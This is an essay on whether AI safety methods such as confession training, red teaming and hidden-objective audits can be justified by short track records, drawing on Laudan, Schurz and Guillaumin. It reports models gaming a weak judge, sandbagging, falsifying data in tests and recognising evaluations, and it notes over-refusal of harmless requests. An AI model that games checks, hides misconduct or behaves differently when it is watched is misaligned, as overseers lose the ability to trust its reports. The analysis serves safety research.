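# Justifying AI safety methods by their track record when little history exists

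## What it means to justify a method by its record

AI safety researchers have devised methods for making AI models behave safely and for finding out whether they do. People tend to defend these methods as they would a drug or a bridge design, by pointing to how well they have worked so far. Philosophers of science have a detailed account of why a good record should count in a method's favour, but it assumes that the method has a substantial record. Most AI safety methods are less than ten years old, and the systems they are meant for keep changing.

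OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a typical young method. After a language model (a program that generates text) answers a user, it writes a second output, the confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed and states whether it followed them. A separate program scores the confession for honesty alone. Nothing in the confession affects the score of the main answer, so training doesn't penalise the model for admitting that it cheated. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to report it in 4.4% of cases.

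Now suppose the company repeats the training on every model it builds, and it works each time. The next model is larger than the others, and a colleague asks why the training should work on it too. "It always has" is an answer, but it is hard to say how good a one. OpenAI called its own results initial evidence, not definitive proof, and left open whether the honesty would hold as the training was scaled up. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that with a newer version of the training, honest admissions became more common on most tests but apparently less common on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which describes a similar technique, calls the effect of training data on honesty in new situations "mostly an open question".

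### Methods, aims, successes and records

A method here is a repeatable procedure for reaching an aim. A one-off repair to a single model does not count, because it cannot be repeated and so cannot build a record. Confession training is a method whose aim is a model that accurately reports its own misconduct. A success is a use of the method that achieves the aim, and the record is the method's known past successes and failures.

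Applying these definitions takes judgment, starting with what counts as success. In the sandbagging test, a score above 50% would stop the model's deployment. Barak and colleagues read the apparent failures and found that most were borderline, because the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but not why it had done so. A strict grader and a lenient one would record different results from the same transcripts. The 4.4% figure also needs care because it is a share of all cases, including those where the model had nothing to confess. If the model misbehaved in a quarter of the cases, 4.4% of the total would mean that about one violation in six went unreported.

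The length of a track record also depends on what is counted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, compares Astra with its predecessor on 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI staff. That is a long record for judging how Astra behaves on such tasks, but only a single entry for judging whether the training that produced Astra will work on the next model.

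And a record holds only *known* successes and failures. A failure that nobody noticed goes into it as a success.

### Being reliable and having reason to think so

A method can be reliable even if no one has reason to believe it is. When a laboratory first tries confession training, the procedure either works on most models of the relevant kind or it doesn't. Later test results can change what people are justified in believing about the procedure, but not whether it works. An unreliable method can also have a good record because of luck or easy tests.

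Philosophers disagree about which of these matters for justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* describes a family of theories, including one that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, on which a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer is unaware of what justifies it. That seems about right for a small child who recognises its mother, but it is much less useful to someone who has to approve the release of a model. Critics of these theories have similarly complained that a standard people can meet without knowing it gives them little guidance. The person approving the release needs grounds they can show to others, and a record is the most obvious candidate.

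### Five methods and their ages

The modern form of training on human feedback dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program. They then trained a second network to predict people's choices, and trained the program to behave in ways that network predicted people would prefer. Others had trained programs on human ratings since at least 2011, but on much simpler tasks.

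*Training on written principles* followed in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and revise its own harmful answers using a list of about ten principles, then trained it on the revisions. In a further round of training, a model judged which of two answers better fitted a principle, and these judgements replaced human judgements about harm.

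*Adversarial testing*, or red teaming, means attacking a system to find out how it fails. The US military used it in Cold War simulations in the 1960s, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), but its use on large language models is recent. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one model to write test questions for another. Later that year, Anthropic published 38,961 attacks by human testers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

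*Reading a model's internal activity* means examining the numbers a network computes while producing its output. Concept activation vectors, an early tool from 2018, find the direction in an image-recognition network's activity that corresponds to a human concept such as stripes. The method is attractive for safety because, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) notes, language models sometimes assert falsehoods while representing the correct answer internally.

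*Auditing for hidden aims* is the newest of the five methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which one team trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, and other teams tried to find the objective. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the exercise to a range of hidden behaviours.

As of December 2026, the oldest of these methods is nine years old and the youngest less than two. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, would probably object that these ages make the field look younger than it is. They reviewed 383 papers, found publications increasing since 2016, and argued that AI safety grows naturally out of older safety engineering in fields such as aviation. The objection has some merit, but decades of safe flying are a record of methods used on aircraft, and using that record to justify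 methods for a language model requires a further argument.

### Training methods and testing methods

Human feedback and written principles are training methods, meant to make a model behave safely. Red teaming, reading internal activity and auditing count here as testing methods, meant to find out whether a model is safe. The label depends more on how a tool is used than on the tool itself. OpenAI, for example, used automated attackers both to train GPT-6 Astra against manipulation and to test it afterwards. To keep testing separate from training, OpenAI took half the prompts in one group of tests from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Confessions are hard to classify because training produces them, but their purpose is to expose bad behaviour, and they do nothing to prevent it.

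The distinction matters because people can check whether training has made a model honest only by testing it. A training method's record therefore consists of test results, and it can be no more reliable than those tests.

OpenAI ran an experiment that makes this concrete. The company trained a model on tasks such as writing a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words, and used a weaker model, one that was bad at counting, as the judge. The trained model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their real length. By the weak judge's scores its accuracy went up, while a stronger evaluator found that it had gone down. Had the weak judge been the only test, the company would have recorded steady improvement. (The confessions, which the same weak judge scored, became more accurate over the same training, and this is the best evidence in the experiment for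 the method.)

So a testing method needs its own record of how often it has detected flawed models and how often it has wrongly flagged sound ones. Compiling this record is hard because someone must already know by other means which models are flawed. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by introducing the flaw themselves.

A test's good record can also become out of date. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for its predecessor. At the highest reasoning setting, however, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently when it is not. OpenAI's system card reports that Apollo, which also had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low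 rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The training may well have worked, but the test had become a less reliable way to check.

### Evidence, reason and convention

Naturalism here means the view that people should judge methods by empirical evidence, just as they judge scientific claims. Philosophers also use the term more broadly. Brown and Luper (2010), in *Naturalized epistemology*, connect it with the idea that the sciences supply the right methods for learning about the world, and trace the phrase "naturalized epistemology" to a 1969 essay by the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine appeared to propose that psychology should replace the theory of knowledge altogether. Jaegwon Kim and other critics replied that describing how people form beliefs does not establish how they *ought* to form them.

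Larry Laudan, another American philosopher, kept the "ought" by reading every rule of method as a claim that a certain means leads to a certain end, as Sankey (1996) explains in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*. Karl Popper's advice to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, which are patches that serve only to save a theory from refutation, becomes "if you want very risky theories, avoid ad hoc hypotheses". Whether that is true depends on how the world is, so evidence can support or overturn it. "Use confession training" likewise becomes "if you want a model that reports its own misconduct, use confession training", and test results bear on that claim. Applying past results to the next model also requires Laudan's rule for preferring methods that have worked.

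One alternative is to defend a method by reason alone. Much traditional philosophy of knowledge relied on careful reflection without empirical investigation, and Roth (1999) characterises naturalism partly by its refusal to rely on truths reached this way. One argument for confession training is roughly of this kind. Barak and colleagues imagine a coding problem so hard that a genuine solution passes the checks 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time, so training rewards the trick. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But admitting to the trick is easy, and so is verifying the admission. As long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average than a lie.

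A naturalist has no reason to reject this argument. But the percentages are invented for the example, and whether the odds are similar for a real model and a real judge is an empirical question. Barak and colleagues call the claim a hypothesis and want to test it at larger scale.

The other alternative is convention. On the reading that Sankey reports, Popper took the rules of scientific method to be conventions. If that is all they are, there is no rational basis for calling one set better justified than another. The equivalent in AI safety would be to defend red teaming by saying that every serious laboratory does it. That gives no reason to think that red teaming finds the flaws that matter, whereas a naturalist would want to know how many it has found and how many it has missed.

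Naturalism is best suited to methods with a long record. Guillaumin (2008) objects that Laudan's version does not satisfactorily explain two fairly common situations in the history of science, when a new method arrives and when a successful rule stops working as it used to. AI safety researchers have many new methods and good reason to fear that successful ones will stop working as they used to. The colleague who asked about the next model has therefore raised the questions of how far a short record justifies relying on a method and what, if anything, can make up for its shortness.

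## Laudan's rule for preferring methods that have worked

The colleague asked about the next model, but "It always has" describes only the past. Inferring future success from past success requires a principle that links them. Laudan proposed one in 1987, as part of a wider account of how evidence can support a rule of method.

### From a rule to the evidence for it

In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan argued that facts, methods and aims in science can each support or count against the others. He was rejecting a view he thought most philosophers of science shared, in which scientists settle disputes about facts by appealing to rules of method, settle disputes about rules by appealing to the aims of science, and have no way to settle disputes about aims. On Laudan's account, the lack of any workable method can count against an aim, and facts can count against a method. For instance, when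 doctors learned that many patients improve after a sham treatment, they had a reason to change how they tested drugs, even though they still aimed to find out which drugs work.

In his later papers, which Sankey sets out, Laudan explains how a fact can support a rule such as Popper's advice against ad hoc hypotheses. The advice assumes that people who follow it tend to get riskier theories, which could more easily turn out to be false. Evidence for that link justifies the rule only for people who want risky theories.

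Popper's rule is a slightly awkward example. If an astrologer's forecast fails and he explains that the client must have misreported her hour of birth, his explanation protects the forecast from refutation. That makes the forecast less risky more or less by definition, so we don't need to survey past astrologers to know it. Sankey raises this difficulty in a note and answers that Laudan never required the support for a rule to be *exclusively* empirical. Confession training illustrates the idea better, since thinking about the word "confession" can't settle whether the training makes a model honest.

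In 1977 Laudan still relied on intuitions about which episodes in the history of science were clearly rational. *Laudan, Intuition and Normative Naturalism* (2020) documents how he came to reject those intuitions. His later view also differs from Goldman's theory of reliable processes. Laudan was concerned with justifying methods, and he held that an action is rational only if the person believes it will serve the aim.

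### The rule and its conditions

Laudan's principle, which he called R1, is that if one kind of action has consistently promoted a certain aim in the past and its rivals have failed to, we should assume that it is more likely than they are to promote that aim in future.

The word "consistently" makes R1 hard to satisfy. The record of confession training arguably doesn't meet this requirement, because honest admissions apparently dropped on the sandbagging test. R1 also requires rival methods to have done badly, so somebody must have tried them. A laboratory that has only ever used one way of getting models to report misconduct can't meet this condition, however well that method has worked. The aim also has to stay the same. Under R1, a record of getting chatbots to admit small lapses does not support a method for getting a capable model to reveal a plan it wants to hide, unless one can argue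 that these are the same aim.

Few methods in any field strictly satisfy all of this. A looser version requires only that a method has served the aim *better* than its rivals. This keeps the main idea and is closer to how people reason in practice. Neither version specifies how many successes make a track record, which is a question for statistics, and neither applies to a method that nobody has used yet.

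Sankey thinks that the justification of methods must at least generally be comparative. A rule of method is a recommendation about how best to reach an aim, so evidence for it has to show that it works better than the available alternatives. Paseau (2024), in *Trumping Naturalism Revisited*, compares two ways to forecast tomorrow's temperature. One is to spin a roulette wheel and read off the number, and the other is to predict that tomorrow will be the same as today. The second has a far better record, and most people would bet on it without knowing any meteorology.

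However, R1's comparison doesn't show whether the better method is good enough, a limitation that matters more for safety than for weather. If one method worked in 30 cases out of 100 and its only rival in 5, the looser rule favours the first, although it will probably fail next time. That ranking is enough for someone choosing between two training methods, but not for someone deciding whether to release a model.

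### Testing rules against the history of science

If rules of method are claims about what leads to what, the history of science ought to contain evidence about them. In the 1980s Laudan and two historians, Arthur Donovan and Rachel Laudan, organised a project at Virginia Polytechnic Institute to test philosophers' claims about science against that history. *Scientific Change*, which Laudan wrote with seven colleagues in 1986, listed the claims, taken from Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos, Paul Feyerabend, Laudan himself and others. Many contradict each other. For example, according to one, a new set of basic assumptions in a science always accommodates everything its predecessor explained, but according to another it seldom does. One claim from Laudan's own earlier work is that scientists judge a theory on its general record of solving problems, rather than on its success with the problems currently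 under investigation.

McAllister's *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science* (2018) reports that the collection contained some 250 claims and that the organisers commissioned tests of 32 of them for the book *Scrutinizing Science* (1988). The organisers concluded that large-scale guiding theories exist and matter in the physical sciences. Other popular claims seemed unfounded to them, including the claims that novel predictions are especially important and that results conflicting with a theory are not especially important.

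C. E. Perrin's chapter, one of the clearer tests, examined the claim that younger scientists are the first to convert in a scientific revolution. Perrin studied 69 chemists from the period when French chemistry was giving up phlogiston, a substance supposedly released in burning, in favour of oxygen. He recorded each chemist's age in 1785 and at the first documented sign of conversion, and he read the results as going against the claim. He was following an earlier study by David Hull and two colleagues of how 67 British scientists responded to Darwin's theory. Those who had accepted evolution by 1869 were on average 39.6 years old when the *Origin of Species* appeared, and those who had not were 48.1. But age accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted the theory, and the older converts had changed their minds as quickly as the younger ones, which a handful of anecdotes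 about stubborn old professors would not have shown.

McAllister mainly objects that most of the project did not work like this. Nearly all 32 claims are about correlations, and a detailed study of a single episode can't establish a correlation. The organisers had ruled out experimental methods because nobody can manipulate the past. McAllister answers that researchers can compare groups that already differ, as Hull did, without manipulating anything. Cushing (1989), in *The justification and selection of scientific theories*, liked the basic idea but doubted the value of testing many separate claims taken from a few philosophers' writings.

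Perry (2022), in the seminar handout *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, reports that another critic, Thomas Nickles, thought really powerful strategies nearly always depend on the context and content of the problem. If Nickles is right, a method's overall record is a poor guide to whether it will work on a particular problem. Its record on problems of the same kind is a better guide, but that record is always shorter.

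Perry also notes that the organisers stripped the philosophers' claims of their normative tone because they wanted to know how science functions. This leaves a serious gap for R1, because knowing whether scientists reward novel predictions does not show whether rewarding them produces better theories. Someone would have to count how often scientists reached the aim when they followed the rule and when they didn't, and the project's design did not require such counts. Several centuries of science have therefore left few records that R1 could use. AI safety researchers have much less history, but they can keep these counts as they work.

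### Worrall's charge of relativism

In a 1988 review, the philosopher John Worrall said that *Science and Values* collapsed into relativism. He argued that if every principle of method is open to change, no one has a fixed standard for showing that science has progressed. People can say only that it has progressed by their current standards, and people with different standards could be equally justified in saying it has not.

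Laudan replied that answering the relativist doesn't require permanent principles. Even if people had reasoned by the same principles since science began, a relativist could still ask what justified them, and their long use would be a weak justification. The answer is to show that some methods are better than others, which evidence about means and ends can do. Sankey agrees with Laudan. If a newer method reaches a given aim more reliably than the one it replaced, the change is progress for anyone who has that aim, even if no method stayed fixed throughout. A field that replaces its methods every couple of years, as AI safety does, can therefore still improve, but someone has to test the old and new methods against the same aim to know whether it has.

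Worrall's second argument is harder to answer. Evidence supports a rule only by some standard of evidence, and one can ask what justifies that standard. Suppose a laboratory supports confession training with the results of 500 test conversations. It might trust test conversations because they have predicted a model's behaviour in ordinary use before, but one can then ask why that should continue. Each answer raises another question, so the chain goes on for ever, loops back on itself, or stops at something nobody has justified. Worrall thought people should stop and admit that they hold some basic principles of rationality without further argument, and he wrote that if this counts as relativism, then relativism wins.

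Laudan anticipated the regress and intended R1 to block it. He wanted a principle that rival schools already accepted, so that they could use it to judge the other rules they disagreed about. He gave two reasons for accepting R1. The first is that nearly all philosophers of science assume it. He thought even Popper's followers could accept it, though Popper rejected induction. The second is that it appears to be a sound rule for learning from experience, and if it is not sound, no general rule is.

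Sankey grants that a determined sceptic can ask for a justification of R1 too. Philosophers who agree on R1 could all be mistaken, but their agreement lets them move on from first principles to the evidence for particular methods. The second reason is essentially that nobody can learn from experience without treating the past as some guide to the future. A sceptic who wants more is asking for an ultimate justification that scientists never ask of one another, and Sankey thinks a naturalist may decline to provide it.

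Stopping there seems reasonable, though it concedes more to Worrall than Laudan would have liked, because R1 now serves much of the purpose that Worrall wanted a fixed core of principles to serve. Sankey answers that R1, unlike a dogma, can still be refuted, because it depends on induction continuing to work. But it is hard to see how anyone could discover that induction had stopped working except by noticing a run of failures and expecting more of them, which is itself induction.

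The regress matters little in practice, because the colleague who asks about the next model already accepts R1 or a similar rule for learning from experience. She wants to know whether the rule's conditions hold in this case.

### Supporting a method by its own record

Defending R1 by its own track record is circular. People who rely on methods that have worked have mostly done well, but using that record to support R1 assumes that past success is a guide to future success, which is what R1 was meant to establish. David Hume made essentially this point about induction in the eighteenth century.

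*The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) retells an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon that shows how little such an argument is worth. Someone who practises counter-induction always expects the opposite of what has happened so far. Her predictions have mostly failed, which by her own rule is a reason to expect them to succeed from now on. Her defence has the same form as the inductive one and an equally true premise, yet the two conclusions can't both be right. Counter-induction can also succeed in practice. For example, if events keep alternating between 0 and 1, starting with 0, a forecaster who always predicts the more common value so far (or 1 if there is a tie) is wrong every time, while one who always predicts the reverse is right every time.

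William Alston called a closely related problem *epistemic circularity*. It arises when people rely on a source of belief to check whether that same source is reliable, as when they check past perceptions by looking again. Alston thought such a check could still justify its conclusion if the source really is reliable. But a crystal-ball gazer can also check the ball's past pronouncements by consulting the ball, and may be just as pleased with the result. The check therefore doesn't separate good sources from bad ones, which is the purpose of a track record.

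This need not be a problem for an ordinary method. The record of the same-as-today forecast comes from thermometers, which don't depend on the forecast. Paseau points out that nobody can judge a success rate without some background beliefs, in this case about past temperatures. This is harmless as long as those beliefs have independent support. But if researchers have only ever checked a testing method's verdicts by running the same test again, they lack that support, and the record shows only that the test gives consistent results. The weak judge in OpenAI's letter-writing experiment, which was bad at counting, could easily have passed such a check.

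### Standards that are not means to an end

R1 takes the aim as given, so Laudan still had to explain how to criticise aims. He answered that it is rational to abandon an aim if there are no grounds for thinking that anyone could achieve it. Gerald Doppelt, Harvey Siegel and other critics objected that this test is not itself an empirical claim (Freedman 2006, *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*). Siegel argued that evidence can show that an aim is out of reach, but not that people ought not to pursue it. The test also doesn't fit Laudan's own formula very well. "Do not chase the impossible" is hardly advice on how to reach some further aim, so at least one of his standards seems not to be a means to an end.

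Freedman replies that the critics confuse two meanings of "natural". Naturalists in the philosophy of science reject claims to knowledge from pure reflection, but they don't have to reject values. Which values guide science is an empirical question that philosophers can answer by studying what scientists do. She accepts that the standards would be different if scientific practice had been different, and that they change if it changes, so there is no fixed test for aims. Freedman thinks this is a mild form of relativism that still leaves room to call some scientific choices irrational. Laudan wanted no relativism at all, so he would probably not have welcomed this defence.

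The critics have a point that also applies to AI safety. Suppose a training method makes a model refuse more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. The method's record can show both effects, but not how many refusals of harmless requests are acceptable for preventing one dangerous answer. People have to decide that before they can say whether the method has succeeded.

Another objection is that some rules need a priori support, meaning support that does not come from observation. R1 is the obvious candidate, because any observation offered in its favour already relies on it. Laudan claims that no general rule is sound unless R1 is sound, which suggests that R1 has a priori support but does not provide it. A mathematical argument from machine learning comes much closer to providing it.

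### Schurz's defence of following past success

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz aims to prove that following past success does as well as the best available alternative, whatever the world is like. This is a weaker goal than proving that induction is reliable, which nobody can do because there are possible worlds in which no method predicts anything. Hans Reichenbach had tried something similar decades before. He compared the inductive reasoner to a fisherman who doesn't know whether there are fish in the sea but takes his net anyway because he has nothing to lose. The attempt failed because a clairvoyant, if one existed, would beat ordinary induction.

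Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, deals with the case of the clairvoyant by applying induction to methods instead of events, which he calls *meta-induction*. A meta-inductivist tracks how well every available method has done and bases her own predictions on theirs. If a clairvoyant appeared, the meta-inductivist would soon notice the clairvoyant's success and follow her predictions.

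In each round of a prediction game, n methods predict the next event, which has a value between 0 and 1, and each receives a score from 0 to 1 for how close it came. The meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of the n predictions. To find a method's weight, she multiplies its total score so far by a number η, raises e to that power, and divides the result by the sum of the same quantity over all the methods. Methods that have done well therefore gain weight quickly, while the weights of methods that keep failing approach zero.

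η controls how fast she learns. With n methods and T rounds, a good choice is η = √(8 ln n / T). If ten methods start with equal weight, and after four rounds one has scored 4 and the others 2 each, the leader has 84% of the weight in a game of five rounds (η ≈ 1.92) but only 14% in a game of 500 (η ≈ 0.19). Its weight is lower in the longer game because plenty of rounds remain and a two-point lead may be luck.

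However the events turn out, the meta-inductivist's total score falls behind that of the best method by at most

ln n / η + ηT / 8.

The first term is the extra loss from starting without knowing which method is best, and it shrinks as η grows. The second, which grows with η, is the extra loss from shifting weight too readily after a few good rounds. With the η given above, the two terms are equal and add up to √(T ln n / 2). Dividing by T shows that the average shortfall per round is at most √(ln n / 2T). Ortner (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction*, notes that this bound cannot be improved in general. It holds for any sequence of events, including one an adversary designed. The only requirement on the scoring is that the average of two predictions never has a greater loss than the average of their losses.

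To use this formula, the meta-inductivist has to know in advance how many rounds there will be. People relying on a method's record seldom know that. Schurz's own version lets η shrink as the game goes on, and the price is a weaker guarantee of √(2 ln n / T) + √(ln n / 8T²). For ten methods, the two formulas give these figures:

| Rounds | Largest average shortfall, number of rounds known in advance | Largest average shortfall, number of rounds unknown |
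|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 0.048 | 0.097 |
| 5,000 | 0.015 | 0.030 |

The guarantee is useful after 500 rounds but nearly useless after five. If the best method has averaged 0.9, a shortfall of 0.48 leaves the meta-inductivist with a guaranteed average of 0.42. When the score is 1 minus the distance between prediction and event, she could guarantee herself 0.5 by ignoring all ten methods and predicting 0.5 every time. The bound of 1.07 excludes nothing, since no two average scores can differ by more than 1. Using fewer methods lowers the bound only slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. With two methods and five rounds, the better of the two formulas still gives 0.26.

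These are worst cases. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* reports that the average loss in realistic scenarios was about 5% of the worst case. But anyone who relies on that figure assumes that their own situation resembles those scenarios, and the theorem was attractive because it required no such assumption.

### What the theorem does and doesn't support

Adopting whichever method has the best record can fail badly, so the theorem does not directly vindicate R1. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* describes a simulation in which a forecaster copied the leading method and switched only when another had pulled clearly ahead. The four methods available to her predicted wrongly whenever she copied them, so her success rate fell towards zero while theirs averaged three quarters. A meta-inductivist using weights did about as well as the four, because she never relied on any one of them alone. Stock tips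 in a bubble can behave in a similar way, since a share that everyone buys for its past returns may crash because everyone bought it. A safety test could fail similarly if developers all adopted it and then trained their models until the models passed.

Copying the leader does work very well when each method's performance is steady. Ortner reports that if the losses come from a fixed random process, the total shortfall stays below a constant however long the game lasts. So R1, taken as advice to pick the winner, is excellent when performance is stable but risky when it isn't, and we can't tell from a record alone which situation we are in.

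The second step of Schurz's argument does rest on observation. Scientific methods of prediction have so far done much better than clairvoyance and guesswork. Given that meta-induction is justified independently, we can reasonably keep favouring them without the circularity that troubled Hume. Sterkenburg, in *The meta-inductive justification of induction*, objects that this justifies only sticking with induction for now, not induction as a general method. Schurz accepts that the justification depends on present evidence and could lapse, but says the same is true of any scientific theory. He takes more seriously the complaint that the argument covers only the next event, and answers it by extending the game to predictions about the distant future.

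Sterkenburg argues in a companion paper on the pool of strategies that the guarantee must also hold when the collection of methods grows. Schurz has results for that case too. Such growth is normal in AI safety, where a promising new method may appear after half the rounds are over.

A more practical limitation is that the meta-inductivist has to see how every method scored in every round, including those she gave little weight. A laboratory that uses confession training on its new model doesn't find out how nine other methods would have done unless it trains nine more models. It also can't easily take a weighted average of methods, because combining half of one training procedure with half of another makes a new procedure with no track record.

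Methods for testing models fit the game better. A laboratory can run ten tests on one model and average their estimates of how likely it is to misbehave, then score each test once the model's real behaviour becomes known, if it ever does. If each new model counts as a round, five models give the laboratory only five rounds, which is the top row of the table. It could instead count every conversation as a round and have thousands within a day. The guarantee would then be tight, but it would cover only those conversations, none of which would involve the next model.

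## What naturalists can say about methods that have no record yet

The first laboratory to try a method has no past results, so it can't apply Laudan's rule. Yet every method that now has a good record was once new, and somebody had to decide to use it. The philosopher Godfrey Guillaumin thinks this problem undermines normative naturalism.

### Two situations that a record cannot settle

In *El naturalismo normativo y sus problemas (normativos)*, Guillaumin (2008) says that naturalism handles two situations badly. One is choosing among untried methods, and the other is when a method with a proven record fails in a new field. His example of the second is Charles Darwin, who tried without success to build his theory using principles of method that had worked in Newtonian physics.

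Guillaumin distinguishes Darwin's case from the old problem of induction, which is that no run of successes makes the next one certain. He grants that a good rule can fail and asks how a rational person should choose its replacement. A laboratory would face this question if its red teaming had worked for years and then stopped finding flaws because new models recognised the tests. The failures would be a reason to stop relying on red teaming, but not a reason to choose any particular replacement.

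### Standardised and heuristic rules

Guillaumin thinks rules differ in how strongly an aim commits people to a particular means, and he sorts them into three grades. Rules in the top grade have a high rate of success in a reliable historical record and are widely accepted among the relevant scientists. Anyone with the aim of such a rule has to use its means. His example is the double-blind trial, in which neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who received the medicine. A laboratory with little money can look for a cheaper double-blind trial, but without one it can't reliably find out whether its new medicine works.

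In the middle grade, the record is only starting to build up and scientists are still coming to agree. In the lowest, people know what they want but don't know how to achieve it, and may even have good reason to doubt that anyone can. Guillaumin calls the top grade *standardised rules* and the other two *heuristic rules*. He compares heuristic rules to the mathematician George Polya's tips for solving problems, such as drawing a diagram when a problem is confusing, which suggest something to try but don't guarantee that it will work.

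By definition, a heuristic rule lacks enough evidence that its means leads to its aim. If rational choice required that evidence, nobody could choose rationally among heuristic rules. Scientists developed standardised rules from heuristic ones by discarding means that worked badly, so the best methods in science would then rest on a long series of choices that were not rational. Guillaumin goes further, saying that even when one rule has some evidence behind it, scientists may rationally try another, because the evidence is too weak to commit them to the first.

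Guillaumin turns this into a dilemma for Laudan, who wanted to ask of every rule whether there is evidence that it serves its aim better than its existing rivals. Guillaumin thinks the question is pointless for a standardised rule, because its rivals were abandoned long ago, and cannot yet be answered for a heuristic one.

The dilemma depends on grouping the middle grade with the lowest. When a method has a few results and its rivals are still in use, Laudan's question is worth asking and has a partial answer. Most tested AI safety methods are in this position. Guillaumin's argument is much stronger for the lowest grade, which arguably includes methods for keeping a system honest when it is far more capable than the people training it.

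### Comparing candidates and presuming in their favour

Guillaumin's alternative is deliberative rationality, a term he takes from the philosopher Christopher Hookway. People who can't compare methods by their track records can still compare them by asking how plausible each one is, whether it could answer the question at all, and whether anyone could carry it out reliably.

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to report its own misconduct and is considering two untried methods, rewarding honest confessions or looking for signs of lying in the model's internal activity. The first requires a judge that can recognise a true admission. The second requires lying to leave a detectable trace that survives further training. The laboratory can discuss which requirement is more likely to hold before trying either method. Guillaumin presents this as something different from evidence about means and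 ends, but the discussion relies on empirical beliefs about what leads to what, so a naturalist should be willing to take part.

The choice still needs some justification, which Guillaumin takes from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Rescher says that a belief has *discursive* justification when it rests on evidence from other, already established beliefs. It has *presumptive* justification when there is an established presumption in its favour and no justified reason against it. A presumption is provisional, but people should give it up only for something more secure. Rescher argues that inquiry couldn't begin without presumptions, because each belief would first need another to be justified.

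Rescher's account has two conditions: there must be something in favor of the belief and no justified reason against it. Guillaumin repeats both, but near the end of his article he writes that the *only* restriction on heuristic rules is the absence of a justified reason against them. That is much too permissive. It would allow training a model on the works of Jane Austen to make it honest, since nobody has looked for a reason against doing so.

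### When the first failure may be grave

A presumption lasts until there is a reason against it, and the clearest reason against a safety method is a failure. Waiting for failures is a sensible way to learn when they do little harm. If a new way of getting a chatbot to admit its mistakes doesn't work, somebody notices a few false reports and the laboratory drops it. But if the first failure is a model that sabotages the systems meant to contain it, the laboratory learns that the method failed only after the damage is done.

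Suppose that relying on a method that then fails would do 1,000 times as much harm as waiting for a better one. Relying on it is better on average only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000. We can't conclude that the chance is that low just because nobody has found a problem with the method, especially when it is new and hardly anyone has looked. A long and serious search that found no problems would strengthen the presumption in the method's favor, but that presumption would then increasingly rest on ordinary evidence.

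Presumptions can't be avoided either, because a laboratory that rejects a new method carries on with its old ones, and someone has to presume that those are adequate. Whether a presumption is enough depends on what it is used to justify. A laboratory that adds confession training and keeps all its other tests loses little if the confessions turn out to be worthless, provided nobody becomes less careful because of them. It would need far more than a presumption to justify dropping those tests because the model now confesses.

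### How the double-blind trial became a standard

Since the double-blind trial is Guillaumin's example of a standardised rule, its history is a fair test of his account. According to *A brief history of the evolution of methods to control observer biases* (Kaptchuk, 2011), blind tests with sham treatments seem to have begun with exorcisms in the late sixteenth century. In 1784 a French royal commission headed by Benjamin Franklin used them to investigate Anton Mesmer, who claimed to heal people with a force he called animal magnetism. The commissioners blindfolded people and told them, sometimes falsely, that they were or weren't receiving the force. People felt the effects only when they were told they were receiving it, whether or not this was true.

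The commissioners didn't need a record of successful blind tests, because they suspected that belief alone produced the sensations and had a procedure that separated belief from treatment. In the tests, people felt a force that nobody was applying, which confirmed the suspicion and gave others a reason to use blind tests too. In 1799 John Haygarth, who took the idea from the French investigators, treated rheumatism with wooden imitations of the metal "tractors" then sold as magnetic cures, and found that they worked about as well as the metal ones.

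For much of the nineteenth century, orthodox doctors used blind tests mainly on healers they distrusted, and those healers used the tests to defend themselves. In a trial of homeopathy in Milwaukee in 1879–80, neither the patients nor the experimenters knew who was getting the remedy and who sugar pills. Kaptchuk finds that conventional medicine began using blind tests only at the end of the century. Doctors had always had good reason to test their own treatments this way, since faith in a respectable medicine can mislead a doctor as easily as faith in magnetism, but they mostly ignored it for about a hundred years.

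Larger trials followed. Between 1911 and 1914 the German doctor Adolf Bingel gave 937 patients either diphtheria antitoxin or plain horse serum, alternating between the two, and he was the only doctor who knew which each patient had received. In the United States the main advocate of blinding was Harry Gold, a pharmacologist at Cornell. *The (Harry) Gold standard* (Podolsky, 2023) traces his work to worries that patients are suggestible and that researchers have unconscious biases. The paper also recounts that simply giving patients medicine seemed to ease angina, a chest pain caused by heart disease, which made the first worry pressing. In Gold's 1937 angina study, the person who asked patients about their symptoms usually avoided finding out which drug they had taken. In a remark that Podolsky quotes, Gold justified blinding by why it works rather than by how often it had worked, calling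 it "a simple expedient which insures a record free of subconscious bias".
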